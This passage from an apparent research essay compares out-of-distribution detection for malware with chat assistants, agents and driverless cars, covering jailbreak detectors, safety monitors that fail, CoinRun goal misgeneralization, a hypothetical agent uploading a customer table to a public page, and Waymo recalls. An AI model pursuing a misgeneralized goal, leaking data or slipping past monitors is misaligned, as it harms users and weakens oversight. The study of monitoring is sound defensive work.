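On Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model trained on web text, typos in 5% of the words in exam questions reduced accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose. Some of the lost accuracy may come from questions the model had memorised. On a version of the exam designed to exclude such questions, accuracy fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of the words. These are averages over many questions, so they don't show whether the score can identify which questions Llama gets wrong.

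Successful jailbreaks were harder to separate from unsuccessful ones. A detector based on the number of extra active features told them apart with 67.8% accuracy, while always guessing "unsuccessful" would have been right 54% of the time.

### Does a model trained on the web have an outside?

The story experiment works because the training data had a clear limit. A common objection to OOD detection for large language models is that their training data has no such limit. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, observe that training on web-scale text has blurred the boundary between familiar and new. Hofmann and colleagues add that, in practice, companies keep their training data secret and train models in several phases, so it is unclear which data should count as familiar.

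The objection is too strong if it means that nothing is new to such a model. Events after the training data ends are new, as Gemini 3's trouble with the date showed, and Llama's accuracy fell when its questions contained typos. But the objection is right that checking whether a prompt appeared in the training data is a poor test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so almost every long prompt is a new sequence, and models handle most of them without difficulty. A familiar prompt can also be unsafe, since people post jailbreaks on the web.

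Whether a prompt is unfamiliar depends on which data it is compared with, so it helps to specify the data. Suppose a bank takes a model pretrained on web text and fine-tunes it on past customer conversations to answer questions about the bank's accounts. A question about Hamlet is familiar from pretraining but lies outside both the fine-tuning data and the intended domain. If a customer asks about a card launched last week, the question belongs to the domain, but the card appears in neither set of training data. Flagging the Hamlet question helps keep the assistant on topic, while flagging the one about the card could warn that the assistant may not know the answer.

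Comparing the fine-tuned model with its base is one way to locate the fine-tuning data, which *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) proposed. The score is the difference between the log-likelihoods that the two models assign to a prompt:

R(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

Suppose a famous line from Hamlet has a log-likelihood of −10 under the base model and −14 under the bank's model, while a question about overdraft fees has −60 and −40. The line from Hamlet looks more familiar if we use only the bank's model, because the line is so well known. Subtracting the bank model's log-likelihood from the base model's gives the line a score of 4 and the overdraft question a score of −20, which correctly ranks the line as less familiar. The subtraction removes whatever makes a text predictable in general, but it requires running two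 models.

The methods draw their boundaries around different data:

| Method | Data that count as familiar |
|---|---|
| Perplexity of a prompt under the base model | Pretraining data |
| Mahalanobis distance and attention pooling, as tested | Articles or sentences used to train the model for its task |
| Fine-tuned model compared with its base | Fine-tuning data, relative to pretraining data |
| T3 | Prompts the operator has selected as safe |
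| SAE score | Text used to train the SAE (children's stories, or chat logs for Llama) |
| Shaheen and Mendelson's transition score | Examples of the operator's domain |

None of these methods needs access to all the pretraining data, so the objection doesn't rule them out. But only perplexity under the base model is still meant to detect what is new to the model as a whole. For the others, the operator decides where the boundary lies by supplying familiar examples, and the method estimates it from those examples.

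### Keeping a model to one domain

OOD detection for language models works best when an operator wants to accept one subject and reject the rest. Shaheen and Mendelson tested this with Google's Gemma 2 models. Their method uses an SAE at each layer to find the ten strongest features of a text, after removing features that are common in all kinds of text. From examples of the domain, it then learns which features in one layer tend to accompany which features in the next. If feature i occurs in N(i) pairs and C(i, j) of these are with feature j, the estimated probability is

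p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

where D is the number of features in the dictionary and α is a small constant that keeps unseen pairs from having zero probability. A text whose features form improbable pairs gets a high score.

The table gives the AUROC for this score and for the comparison between a fine-tuned model and its base. The model is the smaller Gemma, with 2 billion parameters. The AG News results are averages over four tests, each with a different familiar topic.

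| Familiar text and new text | Fine-tuned against base | Layer transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts; film reviews from IMDB | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| Newsgroup posts; sentence pairs from MNLI | 0.999 | 0.970 |
| SNIPS: five kinds of voice command; two others | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| AG News: one news topic; three others | 0.765 | 0.920 |
| CLINC150: requests of 150 kinds; any other request | 0.866 | 0.739 |

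Both methods easily distinguished newsgroup posts from very different text. Nearly every method that Ganguly and colleagues tried also did extremely well at distinguishing mathematics problems from questions about philosophy, literature or cooking. This may be enough for a tutoring service meant to answer only mathematics questions.

Neither method was best on the harder tests. The comparison with the base model did poorly on AG News, perhaps because fine-tuning on one news topic also makes other news more likely under the model. The transition score did poorly on CLINC150, whose 150 familiar kinds of request range from banking to car maintenance. Shaheen and Mendelson argue that the SAE's features are too coarse to separate so many narrow categories. Using the larger Gemma model raised the CLINC150 result to 0.836 but gave worse results on SNIPS and AG News, so a bigger model doesn't reliably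 help.

Some apparent errors came from the labels. When business news was the familiar topic, the technology articles that looked most familiar were largely about earnings and markets, including one on the computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss. An operator might well want to accept that article. Harmful requests within the domain are a harder problem. If a customer asks the bank's assistant how to hide money from a court, a domain detector would likely accept the request because it is about bank accounts.

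### Asking the model

A chat assistant can also say that a prompt looks strange or that it doesn't know the answer. How useful these statements are depends on how well the model is calibrated and how well it abstains, both of which concern its errors rather than whether the prompt is unfamiliar. A well-calibrated model that states 80% confidence, for example, is right about 80% of the time. A model abstains well if the questions it declines are mostly ones it would have got wrong. Researchers can measure this with the same risk-coverage curves that Herzog and colleagues used for malware.

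The typo experiment shows that a model can detect something odd in a prompt and still make a mistake. Suresh and colleagues also tested GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With typos in 5% of the words, its accuracy on the exam fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typos.

A model's remarks about typos in a question are a poor basis for deciding when it should abstain. A 40-word question would contain about two typos, so nearly every question of that length would have at least one. If the model mentions typos in most questions, declining all of those would also discard most of its correct answers. About nine of every 14 errors would probably have occurred without typos, so remarks about spelling do little to identify them.

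Adding a model's written assessment to a prompt can also make another detector less accurate. Ganguly and colleagues added a safety analysis by GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to each prompt before T3 processed it. On a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful and their toxic counterparts, the analysis lowered the SVM version's AUROC from 0.934 to 0.858, probably because it made borderline prompts look more like harmful ones. On a multilingual collection, it raised the alternative version's AUROC for Spanish from 0.952 to 0.982 but lowered it for English from 0.955 to 0.907.

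## Agents that must notice a new situation and ask for help

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Examples include a program that maintains a company's servers, a game-playing network and a driverless car. At every step, a monitor has to decide whether the agent should continue or hand over to someone else.

Noticing a new situation and asking for help is harder than checking single inputs. A malware classifier's mistake on one app has little effect on which app arrives next, but an agent's actions largely determine its later inputs. If it deletes the wrong folder, its next input may be an error message unlike anything in its training data. False alarms also add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of ordinary steps, independently of one another, 87% of ordinary 200-step tasks will have at least one false alarm. To keep that share below 5%,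 the false alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.026%.

Declining to act can also do harm. A security team can often quarantine an app for a day at little cost, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave the company without a working copy. Let p be the probability that the agent's next action is wrong, L the harm if it is, and c the cost of asking, including any harm done while the agent waits. If the helper always knows the right action, the agent should ask when

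p × L > c

With L = 100 and c = 2, the agent should ask for help whenever p is above 2%. If waiting becomes more dangerous and c rises to 10, it should ask only when p is above 10%. An OOD score doesn't directly measure p, L or c.

### Familiar commands in an unfamiliar order

Suppose a software agent has completed 500 sessions for a company. In 200 of them it exported a table from the database, compressed the file and copied it to a private backup. In the other 300 it built a new version of the company's program, compressed it and uploaded it to a public download page. Then, in a new session, it exports the customer table, compresses it and uploads it to the public page.

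The agent has run each of these commands at least 200 times, so scoring each command separately would flag nothing. A pair-based score multiplies the probability of the first command by the probability of each later command given the one before it. For a backup, the score is 0.4 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.16. The table compares this score with the share of past sessions that followed the whole sequence.

| Session | Score from pairs | Share of past sessions |
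|---|---|---|
| Export table, compress, copy to backup | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Build program, compress, upload to public page | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Export table, compress, upload to public page | 0.24 | 0 |
| Build program, compress, copy to backup | 0.24 | 0 |

The pair score makes the leak look more ordinary than a routine backup. The command before the upload is "compress" in both cases, and the score doesn't account for where the file came from.

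Scoring the whole sequence flags the leak, but it also flags the harmless session in the last row. Such false alarms are more common with longer sessions because nearly all of them, like long prompts, are new sequences. The third session is harmful because private data end up on a public page. A rule that tracks where data go could stop this, but someone would have to think of it in advance.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

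An agent can also be skilful at doing the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network through trial and error to earn more reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

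When the researchers placed the coin randomly, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, as opposed to a capability failure, in which the agent would die or get stuck. In training, going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor the intended goal.

The agent had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall passable. The actor reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before it. The two parts had apparently learned different wrong goals.

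Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. But a developer would vary the coin's position only if they already suspected it might move. *CoinRun* (2023) instead let the agent keep learning in the new levels without any information about reward, and reports that it learned to pursue the coin.

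### Why low confidence need not appear

The actor computes a logit for each action, so MSP and the energy score are easy to calculate. But the probabilities show how strongly the agent favours an action, not whether the action serves the intended goal. Suppose the agent gives "right" a probability of 0.97 on open ground, wherever the coin is. When it reaches a coin on a ledge above it, its MSP is still 0.97, and it runs past the coin.

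If the features that the agent computes from the screen are the same with and without the coin, then so is every score calculated from them, including MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance. The classifier that confused dogs with cats had a similar problem.

An agent can also have low confidence when nothing is wrong. It may have more than one good option, such as jumping now or one step later, as with the prompt about a favourite colour.

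### When the CoinRun agent asked for help

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether a CoinRun agent could use such scores to decide when to ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and another, the expert, with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent on levels with randomly placed coins and let the expert choose the next action whenever the first agent's score passed a threshold. They ran each test on 1,000 levels and compared average reward at equal rates of asking for help.

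Five scores came from the agent's output: the probability and logit of its top action, the probability and logit of the action it took, and the entropy, which is higher when probability is spread more evenly. Using any of the five to decide when to ask for help earned more reward than leaving the agent alone, even when it asked rarely, and all five worked about equally well. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and rarely when it came to the coin. Late requests may still have helped because the expert could go back, but a request made after an agent has published a customer list comes too late to undo the mistake.

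The agent also seems to have been no less confident overall in the new levels. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from the training levels, so with the 20th percentile, the agent would have asked at 20% of steps in training. In the new levels it asked at very close to 20% of steps, and the other percentiles gave the same pattern. It would have asked more often if the new levels had made it unusually unsure. The KS monitor described for safety classifiers would therefore have found almost no gap between the scores from the training levels and those from the new ones.

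Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and treats distance from that point as a sign of novelty. It did clearly better than the five output scores when applied to the agent's internal features, but only barely better when applied to the screen image, perhaps because a coin covers so few pixels.

None of these methods beat asking at random. An agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than one that used the output scores, and about as well as one that used Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early. If the agent spends ten steps near the coin and needs only one piece of advice there, asking at random 20% of the time gives an 89% chance of at least one request in those steps, while a score that triggers requests only at the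 wall gives no chance. Deep SVDD on the internal features also led to requests throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin, so its good result is weak evidence that it detected the change.

To see how much room for improvement remained, the researchers trained two more networks to decide when to ask, this time on the new levels. Both did far better than asking at random. The first, which used the screen image, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second used only the agent's internal features. It asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), usually near ledges, where the expert's advice about jumping was valuable.

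Trinh and colleagues suggest that the internal features don't represent the coin at all. The second network's behaviour fits this, but the network might have ignored weak information about the coin because asking for help at ledges worked well enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that their agents missed the coin less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so the coin may have had some influence on them. Training a simple classifier to predict the coin's position from the features would be a more direct test.

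### Coordinating with experts in 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, called YRC-Bench. It has three grid puzzles, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, an agent called the novice learns one set of tasks and then faces a different set, such as larger mazes or blocks in new colours. CoinRun is one of the games, but the new levels differ in difficulty, not in the position of the coin.

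The novice can hand control to the expert at any step and take it back later. Each step the expert takes reduces the reward by α times the average reward per step, and the final score covers several values of α, from small to large penalties.

Choosing a threshold is difficult because neither the expert nor the new tasks are available in training. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulated the situation by training a weakened novice on only a few of the training tasks and using the ordinary novice as its expert. They then kept the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the simulation requires a rough idea of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and they left out environments where they couldn't imitate that drop in performance.

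Of the 23 methods compared, which included thresholds on MSP, energy and Deep SVDD, none came first in more than three environments. This is weak evidence that any method is better than the rest, because if all 23 were equally good and luck decided each winner, we would still expect about one to win three or more. As before, asking for help at random did better than more sophisticated methods in several environments.

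Scores based on logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in ten environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun test. Danesh and colleagues suggest that logits may be enough when a shift mainly affects the agent's behaviour, and that a separate novelty detector may be more useful when the environment looks different. To use this advice, a developer would need to know which kind of shift to expect.

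Networks trained on the new tasks to decide when to ask for help did substantially better than the other methods in 10 environments, so better decisions were possible, as in CoinRun. In 15 environments, these networks worked better with the agent's raw observations than with only its internal features or outputs. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule for deciding when to hand over control.

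Theoretical work also depends on what the agent can distinguish. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) studies an agent that never observes how well it is doing and can learn only by asking a mentor. The aim is for the agent to ask less often over time, which requires the mentor's action for one input to be almost as good for similar inputs. This condition fails in CoinRun if the inputs are features that leave out the coin, because two situations that need different actions would count as the same input.

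### Driverless cars that request advice

Waymo's driverless taxis can request help from people. *Fleet response* (Waymo, 2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones, where a car might send staff a question about which lane the cones are meant to close. A staff member can view the car's camera feeds and answer the question or propose a path. The car's software stays in control throughout and can reject the advice.

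According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), staff respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. This saves a great deal of labour, but a car that doesn't detect a problem may get no help. The malware labelling loop has the same weakness when the classifier is confidently wrong, although an analyst there can take much longer to answer.

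Asking for help can also fail when too many cars do it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation and wait for the answer. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at intersections and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service about an hour later.

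During the outage, the fleet's cars stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times in the affected area. Not all of these stops were at dark traffic signals, and after over 96% of them the car drove on by itself.

Even a small overload can cause long waits. If ten people each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 20 a minute. With 25 requests a minute, 100 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the last will wait another five minutes for an answer. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It works like a batch test, since one such request is routine but hundreds at once suggest a blackout. Waymo can also now mark an area as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests.

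### Closed lanes on the freeway

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs for closed ramps without recognising them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

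Waymo attributes the May cases to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. An OOD detector's novelty score might help a car that fails to recognise a construction zone, but it would do little for one that recognises the zone and gives another hazard priority. The filing does not report which explanation applied to which car, or whether any of them requested help. A car's entry into a closed lane also does not show that the scene was unlike its training data, since a system can make mistakes in familiar situations too.

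An earlier Waymo filing describes a clearer case of a system detecting a problem but not responding adequately. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable.

In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car detects that it may be in one. The company also made more remote assistance available to cars that had entered a zone, and resumed freeway driving on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem continued, with eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

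California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways starting November 11. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the state's motor vehicle department cited the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones, including one by three cars near Burlingame. A car that appeared to try to get around a highway patrol traffic break also contributed to the decision. Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide and issued a recall. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

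A second recall followed a collision at an intersection. According to Claims Journal, the car had followed a police officer's directions, but something then temporarily hid the officer. The report doesn't establish what went wrong in the software. An intersection with no officer in view looks ordinary, so a monitor that scored only the current image would be unlikely to flag it, just as scoring commands one at a time would miss the leaked customer table.

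Waymo finished updating its cars for hand signals on November 6, but in late November it was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes. Keeping the cars off freeways avoids the problem without requiring them to detect an unfamiliar scene, but Waymo could choose that restriction only because it already knew where the incidents were happening.

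## Which conditions the malware methods need, and which open-ended systems meet

Chat assistants and many agents are open-ended systems, meaning that they have no fixed list of tasks or answers. The case for using malware methods on them rests on four premises:

1. In both settings, inputs in use differ from the training data.
2. A score can reveal the difference.
3. When a score reveals a difference, the model is more likely to make an error or cause harm.
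4. Someone can act on the flag in time and at a reasonable cost.

The argument depends on all four conditions. A detector that finds new inputs helps little if those inputs cause no errors, or if nobody can respond to the flags.

### The gap between training and use

Both settings offer good evidence of a gap between training data and later data. The Android detector trained on apps from 2013 and 2014 missed 64.10% of later malware. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues trained on one month of prompts got steadily worse over the next nine months. They point out that harmless prompts also change as people get used to what a language model can do.

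Even a model trained on much of the web receives new inputs, but these may do little harm because language models handle most new prompts well.

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (2025) uses "distribution shift" to mean a difference between training and test data that lowers performance. Under that definition, finding a shift already means finding errors. For a chat assistant, the claim that inputs have shifted and the claim that the shift causes errors need separate evidence.

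The same paper considers only shifts in which the right label for a given program doesn't change, and Piet and colleagues make the same assumption about prompts. This assumption is usually reasonable for malware, although some labels change. It is less reasonable for an assistant that answers questions about current events, or for a safety classifier whose developer keeps adding categories of harm.

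### No score works against every kind of new input

Let φ(x) be the score that an OOD detector gives an input x. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that every such score has blind spots. As long as different inputs can share a score, there are new distributions for which, at every threshold t,

P(φ(x) > t | new) = P(φ(x) > t | familiar)

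The detector then flags the same share of new inputs as of familiar ones, which is no better than chance. This holds even if the score uses the exact distribution of the familiar data. The proof keeps the distribution of scores the same but changes which inputs receive each score.

In one of their examples, a familiar input is a pair of independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of a pair depends only on its distance from (0, 0). To make a new distribution, they draw pairs in the same way but flip the sign of the second number whenever the two signs differ, so (1.2, −0.7) becomes (1.2, 0.7). The flip doesn't change the distance, so a score based on density has an AUROC of 0.5. The typicality test fails for the same reason.

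A score that checks whether the signs match would do better, with an AUROC of 0.75, but its AUROC would be 0.25 if the new pairs always had opposite signs. Choosing between the scores requires some idea of which new inputs will arrive.

The theorem doesn't show that detection fails in practice, because the distributions on which a particular detection score fails may never occur. This argument is weaker in security, where attackers have a reason to look for those distributions.

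Zhang and colleagues also show that a model can fit the data closely and still be a bad detector. Suppose a model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over a million equally common familiar inputs and the other 1% evenly over 10,000 new ones. Each familiar input gets a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each new one gets 1 in a million. The model generates a familiar input 99% of the time, yet it gives every new input a higher probability than any familiar one, so a detector that uses these probabilities would rank the new inputs as more familiar. Zhang and colleagues think errors of this kind are the most likely reason models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

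### Conditions that make detection learnable

If no score works against everything, detection needs some assumptions. Fang, Li and colleagues study which ones are enough in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). They start with a set of possible situations, each pairing a familiar distribution with a new one. They call detection learnable if some method, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest achievable error in every one of those situations as the amount of data grows.

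"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detection isn't learnable if the detector must handle every possible situation. One reason is that familiar and new inputs can overlap. Suppose half of the familiar inputs look exactly like half of the new ones. If 10% of the traffic is new, 90% of these lookalikes are familiar, so the detector should accept them. If 90% of the traffic is new, it should flag them. The detector can't learn which case applies from the training data, because they contain only familiar inputs.

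Fang and colleagues found that, even without overlap, detection is learnable for detectors that use a fully connected neural network only if the number of possible inputs is finite. This includes detectors that apply MSP or the energy score to the network's outputs. If the number is finite, a detector could in principle memorise every familiar input and flag the rest.

Malware detection and chat both meet this condition in principle. An Android app described by 4,561 yes-or-no features has about 10¹³⁷³ possible descriptions, and the number of prompts up to any fixed length is also finite. In practice, nobody could collect enough data to memorise either set of inputs.

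A second, more informative condition, which Fang and colleagues call compatibility, requires that for each familiar distribution, a single detector comes close to the lowest possible error both on familiar inputs and on every new distribution that might accompany them. If the possible inputs are bounded and there are finitely many familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. Fang and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extended the theory to the measures that researchers commonly report, and again found both impossibility results and practical cases where those results don't apply.

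Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, where they allow the amount of training data needed to vary with the situation. Detection can still be impossible even when familiar and new inputs don't overlap, but it becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates them.

The detector accepts an input only if the training data rule out the possibility that it is new. Suppose inputs are single numbers, every new input is more than 0.5 away from every familiar one, and one training example is 3.0. No new input can lie between 2.5 and 3.5, so the detector accepts anything in that range. It never accepts a new input. It rejects familiar inputs that are far from any training example, but these false alarms become rarer as the training data grow.

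Garov and Chaudhuri also proved that it is enough to limit how abruptly the density of the familiar or the new inputs can change, if the two don't overlap. They suggest that detectors may do well on standard tests because the test data have properties like these.

### Describing what lies outside the training data

Malware researchers can often anticipate kinds of new input, such as new families, new packers, new versions of known malware and apps written for later versions of Android. They can leave a family or packer out of training, or test on a later year, and measure the effect. They also know that malware has to run on a real device and still do something malicious, which limits how its writers can change it. Once labels arrive, researchers can see which kinds of change occurred.

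CADE's results suggest that a network that has learned to group malware families often leaves a usable gap between them. But the methods' assumptions don't always hold. In Aghakhani and colleagues' tests, a classifier handled some unfamiliar packers well but raised false alarms on most benign programs packed with another. If a new family has the same features as benign apps, there is no gap between them.

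The developer of a chat assistant has much less information to work with. New inputs might include questions about a product launched last week, a dialect missing from the training data, an unfamiliar file format, or a jailbreak. Some are close to familiar prompts and others are far from them, but the distance doesn't show which ones the assistant will get wrong. For example, when a company changes its chief executive, the right answer to "Who runs the company?" changes even though the question is identical and its distance from the old one is zero.

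An operator can make detection easier by restricting the assistant to a narrow set of topics, so that it is no longer open-ended. The bank in the earlier example can supply past questions about accounts and treat everything else as out-of-distribution. In such tests, detectors separated very different subjects almost perfectly but did worse on neighbouring topics.

### From novelty to error

An input's novelty is often a poor predictor of whether a model will get it wrong. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) calls OOD detection at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. Guérin and colleagues showed that even a perfect OOD detector misses a model's errors on familiar images and rejects its correct answers on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues showed that common OOD scores measure uncertainty or distance in feature space instead of novelty.

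The link between new inputs and errors is strongest when the model can't answer correctly, as when a malware family classifier receives a program from a family that isn't on its list. The link is weaker for detectors that only separate malicious from benign apps. In Herzog and colleagues' main test, no score placed as many as a third of a month's errors among the 400 apps it ranked most suspicious. A chat assistant doesn't choose from a fixed list of answers, so a new subject doesn't force it to make a mistake.

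Some evidence from language models supports the link. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) tested a classifier on types of jailbreak left out of its training data. The classifier was less likely to detect jailbreaks with more distinct strategies, although differences in the amount of training data explain part of the variation.

However, every prompt in that comparison was a jailbreak. In ordinary traffic, most strange prompts may be harmless, so strangeness could be a poor reason to block a particular prompt even if strange prompts are more likely than others to be jailbreaks. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 strange prompts are jailbreaks and the safety classifier misses half of those. Flagging all 1,000 would find the five missed jailbreaks, along with 995 prompts that are either harmless or already caught.

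### How many flags are right

The quarantine that Barbero and colleagues propose and the labelling loop in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) both need experts to examine the flagged apps, so the number of flags has to be manageable.

Let r be the share of inputs that are relevant, meaning those the team wants to find. If the detector catches a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

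share of flags that are right = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

The table applies the same detector, with 95% detection and 5% false alarms, to two streams. The numbers of inputs are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Android apps | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 5,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Relevant inputs | 500 drifting apps | 100,000 |
| True flags | 475 | 95,000 |
| False flags | 225 | 4,995,000 |
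| Share of flags that are right | 68% | 1.9% |

The percentages differ because 10% of the apps are relevant, but only 0.1% of the messages are. The workload also depends on the size of the stream. If the 5,000 apps arrive over a month, the team receives about 23 flags a day, well within the 80 samples an average company can review. If the 100 million messages arrive in one day and each flag takes a minute to check, the provider needs about 10,600 reviewers working eight-hour days.

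Even the malware figure may be too optimistic. Herzog and colleagues' test had between 1,700 and 5,600 new apps a month and budgets of 50 to 400 labels, so a team couldn't label all 700 flagged apps. Their averages also imply that the detector misclassified only about a fifth of the 400 most suspicious apps, even with the score that caught the most errors. The 68% in the table counts apps that have drifted, whether or not the detector misclassifies them.

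A chat provider could try to lower the false alarm rate. For 68% of flags to be correct, the rate would have to be about 0.045%, assuming detection stayed at 95%. Piet and colleagues' retrained jailbreak detector comes fairly close, missing 0.3% of jailbreaks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At those rates, the invented stream would produce 99,700 true flags and 99,900 false ones, so about half the flags would be correct. But that detector learned from labelled jailbreaks, a known kind of harm, so its low error rates are little evidence of how well a general novelty score would perform.

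The provider could also have another model check the flags. If this model kept 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, 85,500 true and 49,950 false flags would remain, so 63% of the remaining flags would be correct. This works only if the second model has information that the first score lacks. The second model may also fail to return a valid score. Leong tested three reasoning models as safety monitors with a limit of 16 tokens, and none returned a valid score on any of 100 prompts because hidden reasoning used up the limit. Software that replaces an empty reply with a default score would hide this failure.

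### Acting on a batch instead of a message

A provider can learn that something has changed by monitoring messages in batches and labeling a few hundred recent prompts after an alarm. This takes much less work than reviewing every flagged message, but false alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do over the steps of an agent's task.

Leong tested a method designed for this problem, called a betting test. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, after each new score T, multiplies the stake by

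1 + λ(T − μ)

where μ is the usual average score and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before T arrives. If the average hasn't changed, the bets have no expected profit, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An alarm at 20 therefore keeps the false alarm risk below 5%, however long the monitor runs. The guarantee requires the exact value of μ. Leong estimated it from 500 scores, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to those results.

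Someone still has to label the sample. In malware detection, antivirus companies produce many of the labels anyway. For chat prompts, someone has to read each prompt to label it, and Piet and colleagues note that privacy restrictions keep researchers from testing detectors directly on providers' traffic. Many requests also have no single right answer, so two reviewers may agree that a request for help with a difficult letter was unusual but disagree about whether the assistant's advice was good.

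### The cases compared

This table compares the cases on six conditions. An adversary makes detection harder, so "no" is the better entry in that column.

| Case | Known training data | Fixed labels | Later ground truth | Adversary | Affordable refusal | Flags track error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Yes | Mostly | Yes, in tests | Usually not | Depends on the use | Partly; worst on lookalike classes |
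| Android malware detectors | Yes | Mostly | Yes, after a delay | Yes | Yes, quarantine | Partly; results vary by dataset |
| Malware family classifiers | Yes | Mostly | Yes, from analysts | Yes | Yes, quarantine | Yes, for new families |
| Classifiers of packed programs | Yes | Mostly | Often, from a sandbox | Yes | Yes, quarantine | Depends on the packer |
| Safety classifiers | Yes, to the developer | Only until the policy changes | Rarely | Yes, some users | Sometimes | Not established |
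| General chat assistants | Partly | No, facts change | Rarely | Yes, some users | For one message, but not for millions | Weakly |
| Assistants limited to one subject | Yes, the operator's examples | Mostly | If staff check answers | Sometimes | Yes, for other subjects | They track the subject |
| Agents in games | Yes | Yes, but training may not reveal the goal | Yes, from the reward | No | Yes, an expert takes over | Often no better than random requests |
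| Driverless cars | Yes, to the developer | Mostly | Yes, from incidents | Rarely | Only if the car can stop safely | Unclear |

Malware classifiers and open-ended systems differ most in whether the correct labels become available later and in how tolerable refusals are. Operators of open-ended systems can improve both to some extent, by paying people to label a random sample of prompts and by having the assistant ask a question when a request is unclear, which inconveniences the user less than a refusal. They have less control over whether the right answers change.

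Developers of open-ended systems can usually search their own training data, even if outsiders can't, so access to training data is less of a difference between these systems and malware classifiers than it may appear. But for a general assistant, knowing that a prompt is absent from that data doesn't help much in predicting whether the answer will be wrong.

### Obfuscated programs and disguised prompts

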